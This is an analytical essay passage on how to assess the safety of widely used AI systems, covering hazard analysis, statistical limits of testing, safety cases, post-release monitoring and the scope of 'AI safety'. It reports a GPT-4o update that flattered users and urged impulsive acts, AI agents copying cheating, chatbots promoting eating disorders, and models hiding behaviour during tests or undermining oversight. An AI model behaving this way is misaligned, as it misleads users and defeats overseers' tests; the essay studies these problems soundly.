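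However, people don't always stay within the context. A teenager might start telling the homework tutor about a breakup. Software can stop a car from driving itself outside a mapped district, but there is no equally clear sign that a student has started using a tutor as a friend. Khlaaf's list of 17 sample applications, which was meant as a starting point for others to extend, includes law, marketing and conservation, but not companionship. The omission shows how easily a careful assessor in 2023 could miss a use that would soon matter a great deal.

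Separate assessments can also miss harm that adds up across uses. If an AI tutor, an AI companion and an AI health adviser each replace a little human contact, the team assessing each one could judge its effect too small to matter. Someone would have to combine the three assessments to find the total effect.

Khlaaf also wants assessors to rank hazards by likelihood and severity, but leaves how to estimate likelihood to later research. STPA does not include likelihood. An analyst can therefore use STPA to find hazards in the companion chatbot and still not know whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

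### When people disagree about what counts as a loss

Nearly everyone agrees that an aircraft should not crash. But some parents would consider it a loss if a chatbot explained contraception to their 14-year-old, and others would consider it a loss if it refused. If the analysts accept both losses, explaining contraception and not explaining it are both unsafe control actions. No design can then meet the requirements, so somebody has to choose whose loss the analysis will count.

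PHASE advises analysts to use published classifications of harm, consult the law, and keep the list to ten losses or fewer. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon argue that writing the list down at least makes omissions visible, so that others can challenge them, but people outside the company can do this only if the company shows them the list. Dobbe acknowledges that these methods can impose power relationships, and wants vulnerable people to take part in the analysis. Teenagers who took part could argue for L4, which parents and regulators might forget, but their participation would not settle the dispute about contraception.

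### A boundary that can always grow

Whether a town keeps its school counsellors depends on much more than chatbots. If the company's analysts include school budgets, they should arguably include local taxes too. Bus routes and cinema prices also affect how often teenagers meet. If the analysts leave out all these factors, their analysis will no longer include H3.

Leveson's rule is to include in the system the conditions that its designers can partly control. This keeps the analysis manageable, but it can exclude the place where social harm happens. A reasonable compromise is to do several analyses. The company could analyse its product, while the school authority analyses its counselling system and treats the chatbot as an outside factor that might reduce demand. PHASE is a little like this, using three connected boundaries for each case study. But those boundaries all belonged to one study,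 whereas a company and a school authority may never compare their analyses.

### Harm without an event

When a teenager gradually stops seeing friends over eight months, there is no obvious single event to put at the centre of a bow-tie diagram. An engineer could choose a threshold, such as a month without meeting a friend outside school, but much of the harm might already have happened by then. STPA suits this case better because a hazard can be a lasting state, but engineers still need a threshold to test whether a safeguard works.

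Fearnley and colleagues think current methods cannot realistically cover systemic harm. They point out that it develops slowly and indirectly, and that politics, culture and economics also influence it, so it is extremely difficult to identify, analyse and evaluate. They are convincing about evaluation, since nobody could say what share of a counsellor's redundancy was due to a chatbot. But they seem too pessimistic about identification. In the Robodebt case, an analyst could have asked when it would be unsafe for the government to send a debt notice. One answer is when the only evidence is an averaged income. Reaching that answer doesn't require forecasting Australian politics, and the government had the power to stop sending the notices.

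### Harm without a controller

Systemic harm is harder to analyse when nobody has that power. In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, some applicants got no interviews anywhere. No single firm caused this, and each could defend its own decisions. An analyst who drew the control structure would find many firms with nobody overseeing them. This finding is useful because it suggests that a regulator should monitor how often the same people are rejected everywhere, but a hazard analysis cannot create that regulator.

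Rismani, Dobbe and Moon also concede that STPA captures social influence poorly because it describes relationships as control and feedback. The AI agents in Vaid's experiments copied their neighbours' cheating even though no agent controlled another. Similarly, if most teenagers in a class spend every evening with AI companions, a classmate who doesn't use one may have nobody to message. An analyst could list this as a hazard but would struggle to say whose action was unsafe.

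## Can tests and safety cases show that a widely used AI system is safe?

A company can test its chatbot without a theory about who controls whom, by running thousands of conversations and counting the harmful ones. If it finds none, it can easily calculate the highest failure rate that is still plausible. For a product with a billion users, that rate can still mean many harmful conversations.

### What a clean record proves

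Suppose a chatbot fails in a fraction p of its conversations, and a failure in one conversation makes a failure in the next neither more nor less likely. Then:

chance of n conversations without a failure = (1 − p)ⁿ

The higher p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. Statisticians often look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

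For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n, which is called the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure in at least 95% of tests of n trials.

The relief valve on the pressure vessel may fail at most once in 150 demands, so 450 test demands without a failure would be enough. Testing a chatbot is much harder. After a million test conversations without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as three in a million. If people have a billion conversations a day with it, that would mean 3,000 failures a day, and the test can't distinguish this from zero. To rule out more than one failure a day, the company would need three billion test conversations without a failure, which is as many conversations as its users have in three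 days.

Somebody also has to recognise the failures. Reading a million conversations at a minute each would take one person about nine years of full-time work, so companies often use other AI models as graders. If the grader misses half the failures, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ n.

Even before AI, engineers could not test for very rare failures. IEC 61508's lowest target failure rate for continuous operation is one dangerous failure per billion hours, and confirming it by testing a single system would take about 340,000 years. Engineers instead calculate such rates from the failure rates of separate parts. A neural network has no such parts, so its developers depend more on testing the whole system, which is not enough to confirm rates this low.

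### When conversations are not separate trials

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and chatbot tests often break that assumption. Suppose 10,000 people test a companion chatbot for three months and have 100 conversations each, for a total of one million. If the harm is a gradual loss of friends, each person is one trial, not 100. The limit is then three in 10,000 people instead of three in a million conversations. Among 1.2 billion users, that allows up to 360,000 cases. If the harm takes a year to appear, the three-month test contains no relevant trials.

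Repeating test questions creates a similar problem. A company could write 1,000 questions and run each 1,000 times. If a failure depends mostly on the question, those million runs give about as much evidence as 1,000 independent trials.

Test conversations also have to resemble real ones. People find new uses for a chatbot and new ways around its safeguards, and an update can change its answers to questions it used to handle well. Good results from earlier tests therefore might not apply to the current model.

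### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A tester can learn more from each question by asking it many times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each question was to produce a harmful answer, even when most of the answers were refusals. They used the ten riskiest questions in a small test to predict how risky the worst question in a much larger set would be.

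Their method relies on a pattern. Each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks towards zero by roughly the same factor. For example:

| Number of questions | Chance that the riskiest one produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 1 in 460 |
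| 100,000 (forecast) | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1 in 60 |

In this invented example, the exponent falls by a third at each step, from 6 to 4 to 2.67 to 1.78. Such a trend could warn of a harmful answer even if none appeared in the test.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for help with making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful, but a factor of ten is a wide margin when deciding whether to release a product. Across all their forecasts of the riskiest question, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

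Jones and colleagues tested the method only on sets up to about a thousand times larger than the original, but a billion conversations is a million times more than 1,000 test questions. They expect the pattern to continue that far, but checking would have been too expensive. They also assumed that users would ask the same kinds of question as the testers. The method works only for behaviour that somebody can identify in a single answer, such as giving instructions for making a poison, so it can't be used for a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot, which isn't visible in any one answer.

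Other researchers want to see what rare misbehaviour looks like before release. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples of it. No training method from earlier research beat the simple baseline of sampling from the model until it misbehaves and then training it on those examples. If a behaviour occurs once in a million answers, finding each example this way takes about a million samples.

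### Right once and right every time

Developers usually report how often a model answers correctly on one try, but a hospital or benefits office needs it to answer correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference using 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions.

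The researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every question. They used the results to calculate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The third column below shows what that chance would have been if errors were independent of each other.

| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 correct if errors were independent | All 16 correct, as measured |
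|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |

The models did much worse over 16 answers than on one, but much better than they would have if their errors were independent, because errors cluster on particular questions. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts. Asking such a question again does not help, and everyone who asks it gets a wrong answer.

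Testing similar questions may not reveal the fault either. In most families that caused errors among the 12 best models, only one of the four questions did so. A tester who tried only the other three would have found nothing wrong. Different models also often failed on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models made errors on the same question.

These scores do not measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. People answered the original question in each family correctly 91% of the time, below the best models' score on a single try, and nobody tested whether people would be right 16 times in a row.

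### An update that passed its tests

Even a large, reliable test can measure the wrong thing. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

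OpenAI had run automated tests of the update, covering mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, though they also included questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

The automated results generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems. Some staff said the model felt slightly "off", but OpenAI relied on the positive results instead.

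More test conversations would not have helped, because nobody was counting flattery as a failure. The comparison between users was misleading, because people enjoy flattery and OpenAI counted their enjoyment as a success. The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

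OpenAI had finished releasing the new version by 25 April. It did not say how many people had used it, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

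So hundreds of millions of people may have been exposed to the fault, but for less than a week. OpenAI later added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over behavioural problems, even when they were hard to measure and users' ratings were good. The quick withdrawal worked because the change was obvious within days. If the update had made people slightly lonelier over a year, OpenAI would not have detected the effect by watching the data for a weekend.

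### How a safety case works

In a safety case, engineers have to explain why their test results support the conclusion that a system is safe. A good one might have led someone at OpenAI to ask why approval from users was evidence of safety. It has four main parts, which a clinic using a general-purpose model for advice about medicines could fill in like this:

| Part | The clinic's version |
|---|---|
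| Claim | The model is acceptably safe for answering nurses' questions about doses |
| Context | Adult patients, 40 listed medicines, 50 questions a day, and a pharmacist who checks every answer |
| Argument | An unsafe dose reaches a patient only if the model recommends it and the pharmacist misses it |
| Evidence | No unsafe dose in 3,000 test questions. The pharmacist caught 95 of 100 errors that the clinic had planted |

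By the rule of three, the model recommends an unsafe dose in fewer than one answer in 1,000. The pharmacist misses about one error in 20. Multiplying these rates gives at most about one unsafe dose getting past the pharmacist per 20,000 questions, or one every 400 days. The clinic has to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

Writing out the argument shows where it is weak. The multiplication is valid only if the pharmacist catches the model's errors as reliably as the planted ones, and the model's wrong doses may look especially plausible. The 3,000 test questions must also resemble the nurses' real questions, and the evidence no longer applies once the developer updates the model.

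*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957. Other British industries adopted them after their own disasters, including the offshore oil industry after the Piper Alpha explosion and, most recently, the builders of high-rise homes after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people. A regulator sets goals and the company has to show how it has met them, which suits technologies that change faster than detailed rules can.

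There is little robust evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt them mostly because the idea seems sensible. Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Someone whose job is to write a document concluding that a system is safe may not look hard for evidence that it is unsafe.

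### The BIG argument

The clinic's safety case leaves out a lot, including whether patients who speak little English get worse advice and whether the model was trained on good data. Habli and colleagues propose a structure that links such questions. They call it BIG, for balanced, integrated and grounded, and it combines up to four kinds of argument:

- An ethical argument that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy fall fairly on everyone affected.
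- A system argument that the equipment, software and staff together remain safe, including when conditions go beyond those that the designers intended.
- An argument about any model that developers trained for one purpose, covering its data, training, testing and use.
- An argument about any general-purpose model, covering its dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them.

The links between these arguments matter most. Habli and colleagues illustrate these links with an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors know that a sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. The engineers checked for this hazard and found that the model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for doctors treating the same patients. After they retrained the model with a penalty for large changes and with information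 about how the dose was changing, the rate fell to 8%.

Anyone reviewing that safety case can follow the reasoning from an injury to a line in the training program. They can also see that the model still makes large changes more often than doctors do, and ask why 8% is good enough.

The reasoning is harder to follow when it starts from a harm to society. Under the ethical argument, a developer must show that its system does not entrench existing inequalities and that no group bears only the risks. This gives systemic harm a place in the safety case, but Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into specific requirements. A company can begin its safety case with the claim "our companion chatbot does not weaken school counselling" and have nothing to support it.

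### What frontier developers try to show

The most advanced AI companies have mostly used safety cases to argue that a system will not cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (2024), an influential proposal by Clymer and colleagues, sets out arguments for this claim. The simplest is that the system is not capable of causing a catastrophe. If the system is capable of this, the developer can argue that safeguards would stop it, that it would behave well even without safeguards, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

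In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make three main objections to this line of work from the standpoint of traditional safety engineering.

They argue that AI developers focus on whether a finished model is ready for release, while engineers build a safety case throughout a system's life, from the start of design to retirement. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash during tests. For an AI model, those decisions would include which data to leave out of training.

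They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. One published outline gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why the evidence is sufficient. Safety engineers call it "paper safety" when a document merely confirms what a company had already decided.

Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues also question whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it causes harm on that scale. They mention sycophancy as a harm that such definitions leave out.

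Developers can reasonably reply that an argument that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon holds for every user and every country, so nobody has to list the model's uses first. Concentrating on catastrophes also makes sense if a company could not learn from the first one and try again. Clymer and colleagues acknowledged that much remained to be done. None of the 16 example arguments they rated got full marks on all three criteria: whether developers could make it soon, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would work for very powerful systems.

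Feakins and colleagues criticise developers, but also credit them with publishing test results, describing known risks when they release a model, and setting capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. These practices resemble the logs and integrity levels of traditional safety engineering. The main claim of the safety case that Feakins and colleagues sketch is that a frontier system does not lead to a catastrophe, and its two hazards are deceptive behaviour and help with weapons. They describe increased sycophancy as a risk that the person responsible might choose to accept. Their method could cover psychological and systemic harm, but they have not yet shown how.

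Developers usually cannot argue that a model lacks the capability to cause psychological harm. A companion chatbot must be able to comfort lonely people to serve its purpose, but comforting them could also make them dependent on it. By contrast, a model that cannot explain how to grow a pathogen is still useful for nearly everything else.

### When nobody states the context

A safety case needs a context of use, which a general-purpose model often lacks. Khlaaf calls evaluating the risk of such models intractable for this reason, and Habli and colleagues agree that leaving the context open conflicts with established safety engineering. But they point out that some behaviours would be worrying in any context, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining oversight. They want strong assurance that models do not show these behaviours, rather than a label of safe or unsafe for each behaviour.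 They would then assess the safety risk as soon as the context is clear. The developer could provide the assurance, and whoever deploys the model could assess the risk.

This division of labour works well for the clinic, which has staff, records and a defined task. It works much less well for consumer products, such as a chatbot used at home, because there is no organisation between the developer and the user, so only the developer is in a position to write the second half of the safety case.

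A developer could make a narrower claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety directly from claims that hold only under stated constraints. "Safe for adults who use it for less than an hour a day" would be a constrained claim. The developer would then have to enforce the limit or show that people keep to it.

A developer could also treat its users' recent conversations as the context and test the model on a sample of them. Jones and colleagues hope that past questions will often resemble future ones. But after the sycophancy update, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A test on conversations from early 2024 would therefore have included too few requests for such advice.

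### Three levels of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, propose evaluating AI systems at three levels. At the capability level, researchers test the model and its data. At the human interaction level, they study what happens to people who use the system. At the systemic impact level, they look at effects on society, the economy and the environment.

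For sycophancy, a capability test might measure how often the model agrees with a false statement. A study of human interaction might follow people for three months to see whether they become more confident in their mistaken beliefs. A study of systemic impact might examine whether family courts are handling more disputes in which a chatbot had told both parents they were right. Good results at one level do not guarantee good results at the next. For example, a model that rarely agrees with falsehoods could still harm users who repeat a question until it agrees.

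Some effects are also too small to notice in one person but large in a population. Others exist only across many conversations. If a million students each get good help with an essay from the same model, no one could tell from a single essay that they have all started to write alike.

Weidinger and colleagues reviewed the available evaluations in October 2023 and found that most concerned capabilities, with few at the other two levels. Researchers have since begun to evaluate human interaction, for example with the month-long trials of ChatGPT and of warmer and colder chatbots. But the rule of three also limits what these trials can show. If 2,000 people use a chatbot for a month and none comes to serious harm, the rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or 1.8 million people among 1.2 billion users.

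Systemic impact remains the hardest to study because many other things also affect courts, schools and labour markets. Before release, researchers can only forecast it or study similar technologies. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) adds that people deciding whether to adopt a model commonly rely on the developer's published results instead of running their own tests. If the developer has measured only capabilities, a school that adopts the model will probably know nothing about its other effects.

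### What monitoring after release would need

Medicines can also have rare or slow harms that tests miss, so regulators keep monitoring them after approval. How a harm can be detected depends partly on how common it is without the drug. Around 1960, thalidomide caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Such defects were otherwise so rare that doctors noticed the cases and connected them with the drug. In 2004, Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx after a long trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Individual doctors could hardly have spotted this, because many patients who take painkillers have heart attacks anyway, so a comparison group was needed to detect the increase.

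Most psychological harm from chatbots would resemble the Vioxx case. Depression and loneliness are common, so an individual report rarely shows whether a chatbot contributed. Monitoring would therefore have to start with a baseline of how often the problem occurred before the product or update was released.

A test of an update would need a comparison group. Suppose one user in 1,000 normally goes to hospital with a mental health crisis in any three-month period, and an update raises that rate by 10%. Among 1.2 billion users worldwide, that would mean 120,000 more people going to hospital every three months. With 10,000 people on each version, researchers would expect 11 cases on the new version and 10 on the old one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With a million in each group, they would expect 1,100 and 1,000, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

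AI companies can run randomized trials more easily than drug companies, because they can assign an update to a million randomly chosen users in an afternoon. But they usually can't see which users go to hospital. To find out, they would need surveys or medical records, and the users' consent.

This comparison would still miss harm to institutions. If a town closes its school counselling service because many teenagers use a chatbot, teenagers in both groups lose it. Researchers would have to compare whole towns, perhaps by releasing a product in 20 towns a year before releasing it in 20 others. Even if the product had a billion users, the study would have only 40 towns to compare, so it could detect only a large effect.

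Comparisons can show only the outcomes somebody chose to measure, so a reporting system would still be useful for finding unexpected effects. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, set up after thalidomide, lets doctors and patients report suspected side effects of medicines to the regulator. For chatbots, doctors and teachers would first have to ask which system a person uses and how much. Reports would also need to name the version. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year up to May 2025, so a harm that takes 18 months to develop could not be traced to any one of them.

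Finally, someone must be able to withdraw the product. A drug regulator can suspend a medicine even if the manufacturer objects. OpenAI removed its sycophantic update quickly, but it was judging its own product, and users had started to complain. It is much less certain that a company would act as quickly to remove a harmful version that its users loved.

### Outside assessors

AI companies have given outsiders more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently,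 but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assessors probably won't cover much of the harm to society. They specialise mainly in what models can do, whether models deceive people and how models work inside. These topics belong mostly at the capability level. None of the assessors is known primarily for studying schools, courts or labour markets.

Assessors with access to an AI company could help people who study how its systems affect society. They could check how the company counts conversations about suicide, whether those numbers changed after an update, and whether managers overruled staff who felt that something was wrong with a model. But this access would not show them how many school counsellors a town has lost, because the school authority holds those records.

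## Which harms should a safety assessment cover?

If a chatbot costs a town its school counsellors, somebody ought to assess that harm, but it need not be a safety engineer at the chatbot company. People who argue about the scope of AI safety often mix up two questions: whether anyone must assess a harm, and whether safety engineers must. They mostly hold one of four positions, which would treat the same harms differently:

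| Harm | Physical harm first | Physical and psychological harm | Catastrophes first | All harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg | Included | Included | Low priority | Included |
| A companion chatbot worsens a user's depression | Left to others | Included | Low priority | Included |
| A hiring model shuts out women | Left to others | Only the distress it causes | Low priority | Included |
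| A model helps someone start a pandemic | Included | Included | Top priority | Included |

### Physical harm first

In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) argues for a narrow scope, partly because no agency or profession has the time and attention to deal with every effect of AI. He thinks the people who stop criminals from making bioweapons with AI probably shouldn't also be the ones who make sure that image generators reflect ethnic diversity. If they were, political fights over the images could damage the work on weapons. A person who had attended a White House advisory committee meeting told him of a worry that "AI safety" would come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI".

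Later events give this worry some support. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, both politically contested topics. The institute kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks, so the broad scope did not end that work.

Albergotti's comparison with the US workplace safety regulator, which leaves discrimination to others, works because the others exist. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission handles discrimination at work, and since 1978 federal agencies have had a rough test for it called the four-fifths rule. If an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of an unfair effect. Suppose a hiring model invites 60 of 100 men to an interview and 42 of 100 women:

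42% ÷ 60% = 0.70, which is below 0.80

An employment lawyer can assess unintended discrimination without using safety engineering methods such as fault trees. But leaving a harm to another agency protects people only while that agency does its job. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against this kind of discrimination. For other harms, such as a teenager becoming dependent on a chatbot, it is much less clear which agency is responsible.

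### Adding psychological harm

*Risk of What?*, by Fearnley and colleagues, argues that safety assessments should cover psychological harm as well as physical harm. It bases this argument mainly on social media. Laws written for static websites did not suit platforms where users post their own content, so governments wrote new ones, largely out of fear for users' mental health. American states passed at least 50 laws on children and social media, and Australia banned under-16s from having accounts.

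This precedent shows that legislators can take psychological harm seriously, but engineers also need a way to assess it. Fearnley and colleagues point to better mental health statistics and questionnaires, and suggest that engineers work with mental health professionals. Engineers similarly found outside help when they began to assess environmental damage.

Some of the hazards are testable. Fearnley and colleagues cite a study in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave chatbots prompts containing phrases such as "thinspiration". The chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23% of the prompts. The study did not measure whether such answers make anyone ill, but a developer could run the same prompts before every release and set a limit on the share of harmful answers.

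Fearnley and colleagues exclude systemic harm from safety assessments because they think existing methods cannot handle it and fear that including it would leave safety engineering without clear bounds as a discipline. They treat "safe AI" as one part of "ethical AI" and assign social, political and economic harms to the broader category.

### Is a harm out of scope because it is hard to measure?

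Being hard to measure is a weak reason to leave a harm out of a safety assessment. The IEC concedes that nobody can in general assign a probability to a software fault, yet its functional safety standard covers software. Nobody has measured the risk of human extinction from AI either, but few people would consider it out of scope for that reason.

Systemic harms can also be easier to measure than psychological ones. The four-fifths rule measures one kind of systemic harm by dividing one number by another. Measuring dependence on a companion chatbot, a psychological harm that Fearnley and colleagues would include, takes months of research with a comparison group, and researchers still disagree about the results.

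When a harm is hard to assess, a company can honestly claim less about it. An unsupported claim about school counselling could be worse than none, because readers may assume that somebody checked it. The company could instead list the hazard, describe how it might arise, and state that nobody has estimated the risk. The assessment would be incomplete, but school authorities would know what to look for.

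Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, suggest another way to include social harms without having to evaluate each one. An assessment would still end with physical, psychological and environmental harm, but it would treat social harms as possible causes. They compare several scopes using six scenarios:

| Scenario | Narrowest scope that clearly covers it |
|---|---|
| A self-driving car misreads stop signs and crashes | Traditional |
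| A health screening system works less well for patients with dark skin | Traditional, plus fairness in who suffers the harm |
| A medical system weakens trust in doctors' judgement | Also social harms that directly cause core harms |
| AI-written fake news weakens confidence in regulators | Also social harms that indirectly cause core harms |
| A sentencing system recommends longer terms for one racial group | All harms |
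| AI-generated posts weaken confidence in an election result | All harms |

They favour the scope that includes indirect causes. That scope works well for fake news. If false stories lead people to distrust a medicines regulator, and some then refuse a vaccine and die, an analyst can trace the stories to deaths that any safety engineer would count as harm.

This approach works poorly for the sentencing system. Habli and McDermid say the system might be relevant as an indirect cause of harm, though its direct impact is harder to establish. But if a man serves two extra years in prison because of his race, most people would call those two years the harm, whether or not prison also made him ill. An assessor should not have to find an illness before counting them as harm.

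### Does a low threshold let everything back in?

Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress. They include passing frustration and sadness because a definition that required a diagnosis would miss much of what users go through. They argue that a system that can cause such mild harm is not necessarily unsafe, since the risk may still be acceptable.

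That reply is right as far as it goes. A bruise is an injury, and engineers don't condemn every machine that might bruise someone. They rate a bruise as minor and an amputation as severe. For distress there is no agreed scale, and at the size of a chatbot's audience the choice of scale can decide the result. Suppose that in one week a chatbot briefly frustrates 100 million people and pushes 100 others into serious depression. If an assessor counts a moment's frustration as one millionth as bad as a depression:

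100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 100

The two harms are then equal. At a weight of one hundred-thousandth, the frustration counts ten times as much as the depression, which would imply that a company should fix its slow servers first. Nobody has evidence for either weight. An assessor could avoid the problem by reporting the two groups separately, or by setting a higher threshold, such as distress that lasts for weeks or interferes with work or school.

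A higher threshold doesn't solve the other problem, which is that systemic harms upset people. Fearnley and colleagues themselves think it reasonable to suppose that people wrongly accused of debts, or wrongly arrested, suffer psychologically. So an assessor of Robodebt would have to count the fear its letters caused, and an assessor of a hiring model would have to count the disappointment of the people it wrongly rejected. This would bring back much of the systemic harm that Fearnley and colleagues wanted to exclude.

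A safety assessment that counts only distress misses harm that nobody notices. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, discusses a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons tied to gender or race. If the system gives no reasons, she cannot complain, because the proof is inside the system. She may be disappointed, but she won't suffer the distress of knowing that she faced discrimination. The assessment would therefore find less harm the better a system hides its reasons, and so would favor systems that hide them.

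### Values under the sun

Fearnley and colleagues' worry about the bounds of the discipline seems stronger to me than their worry about methods. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. He complained in the university's *Expert comment* on the 2023 AI Safety Summit that the governments' declaration had stretched "safety" to include human rights and the UN's development goals, or "pretty much all values under the sun".

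But Tasioulas also said he hoped the stretching was an admission that the focus on existential risk had been "unduly restrictive". Fearnley and colleagues leave this out. He was criticising both a vague word and the narrow agenda that many people had attached to it, so his remarks don't clearly support keeping the scope small.

If "safety" covers every value, calling a system safe tells a hospital very little about what the developer has checked. One remedy is to narrow the term, and another is to require anyone who uses it to list the harms they assessed, as a valve's specification lists the pressures it can withstand. The list would work with any of the four positions, and readers who disagreed with the developer's position could see which harms had been left out.

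### Catastrophes first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than a decade that AI could kill everyone, told Albergotti that preventing this needs a different name from making sure banks' AI lends fairly. He thinks it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which also works on existential risk, made the milder request that people name their concern, such as deepfakes.

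The best argument for this position is that some mistakes can't be corrected. A court can order a bank to compensate people it turned down, but nobody could compensate the victims of human extinction. The numbers also get large quickly. If there were a one in 100,000 chance each year that AI would kill all 8 billion people:

8,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 80,000 expected deaths a year

That would justify a great deal of work even for someone who thought extinction very unlikely. But the probability is invented. At one in 10 million, the same calculation gives 800 expected deaths a year, and no test could distinguish between the two probabilities.

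Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that catastrophes should not define the field. They point out that most technical research on AI safety uses existing models and is not specifically about catastrophes. Language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because both were in the training data, so it would be strange to count only filtering out the instructions as safety research.

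They also expect the narrow definition to exclude people from safety research. Two teams could run nearly identical experiments on a current model, but only a team already worried about future catastrophes would describe its work in those terms and so count as doing safety. A company could also talk at length about dangers from future systems while resisting rules for the ones it sells.

These arguments count against limiting a safety assessment to catastrophes, but they are weaker against giving catastrophes priority. Yudkowsky's comment about loans is consistent with thinking that they matter. He also guessed that people who work on bias want to broaden the vocabulary in order to stop efforts to prevent extinction. He gave Albergotti no evidence for this, and the history of the word does not clearly support either side.

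### Does redefining safety weaken it?

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", their term for keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while changing what the words mean.

Khlaaf and Myers West's clearest example is the safety case. In older industries, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers then use a safety case to show that a system stays within that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework for its most advanced models derives a target from the safety case itself. For the pressure vessel, this would be like letting the manufacturer choose a limit of one fatal rupture in 1,500 years while writing the document that shows the valve meets it. They trace the older division of labour to Chauncey Starr, who thought that in a democracy a technologist's role ends once he has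 quantified the risk.

They are particularly concerned about military AI. The US Department of Defense set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models. They say the task force chose broad capability tests over established military safety methods. A model's score on puzzles barely helps predict whether it will pick the wrong target.

Khlaaf and Myers West defend an older meaning of safety, but their criticism hardly applies to people who want safety assessments to cover bias or psychological harm. They criticize definitions based on alignment (making a model pursue what people intend), capabilities and speculative catastrophes. Adding "unfair rejection" to a list of losses doesn't change the rest of the method, including the limit on risk.

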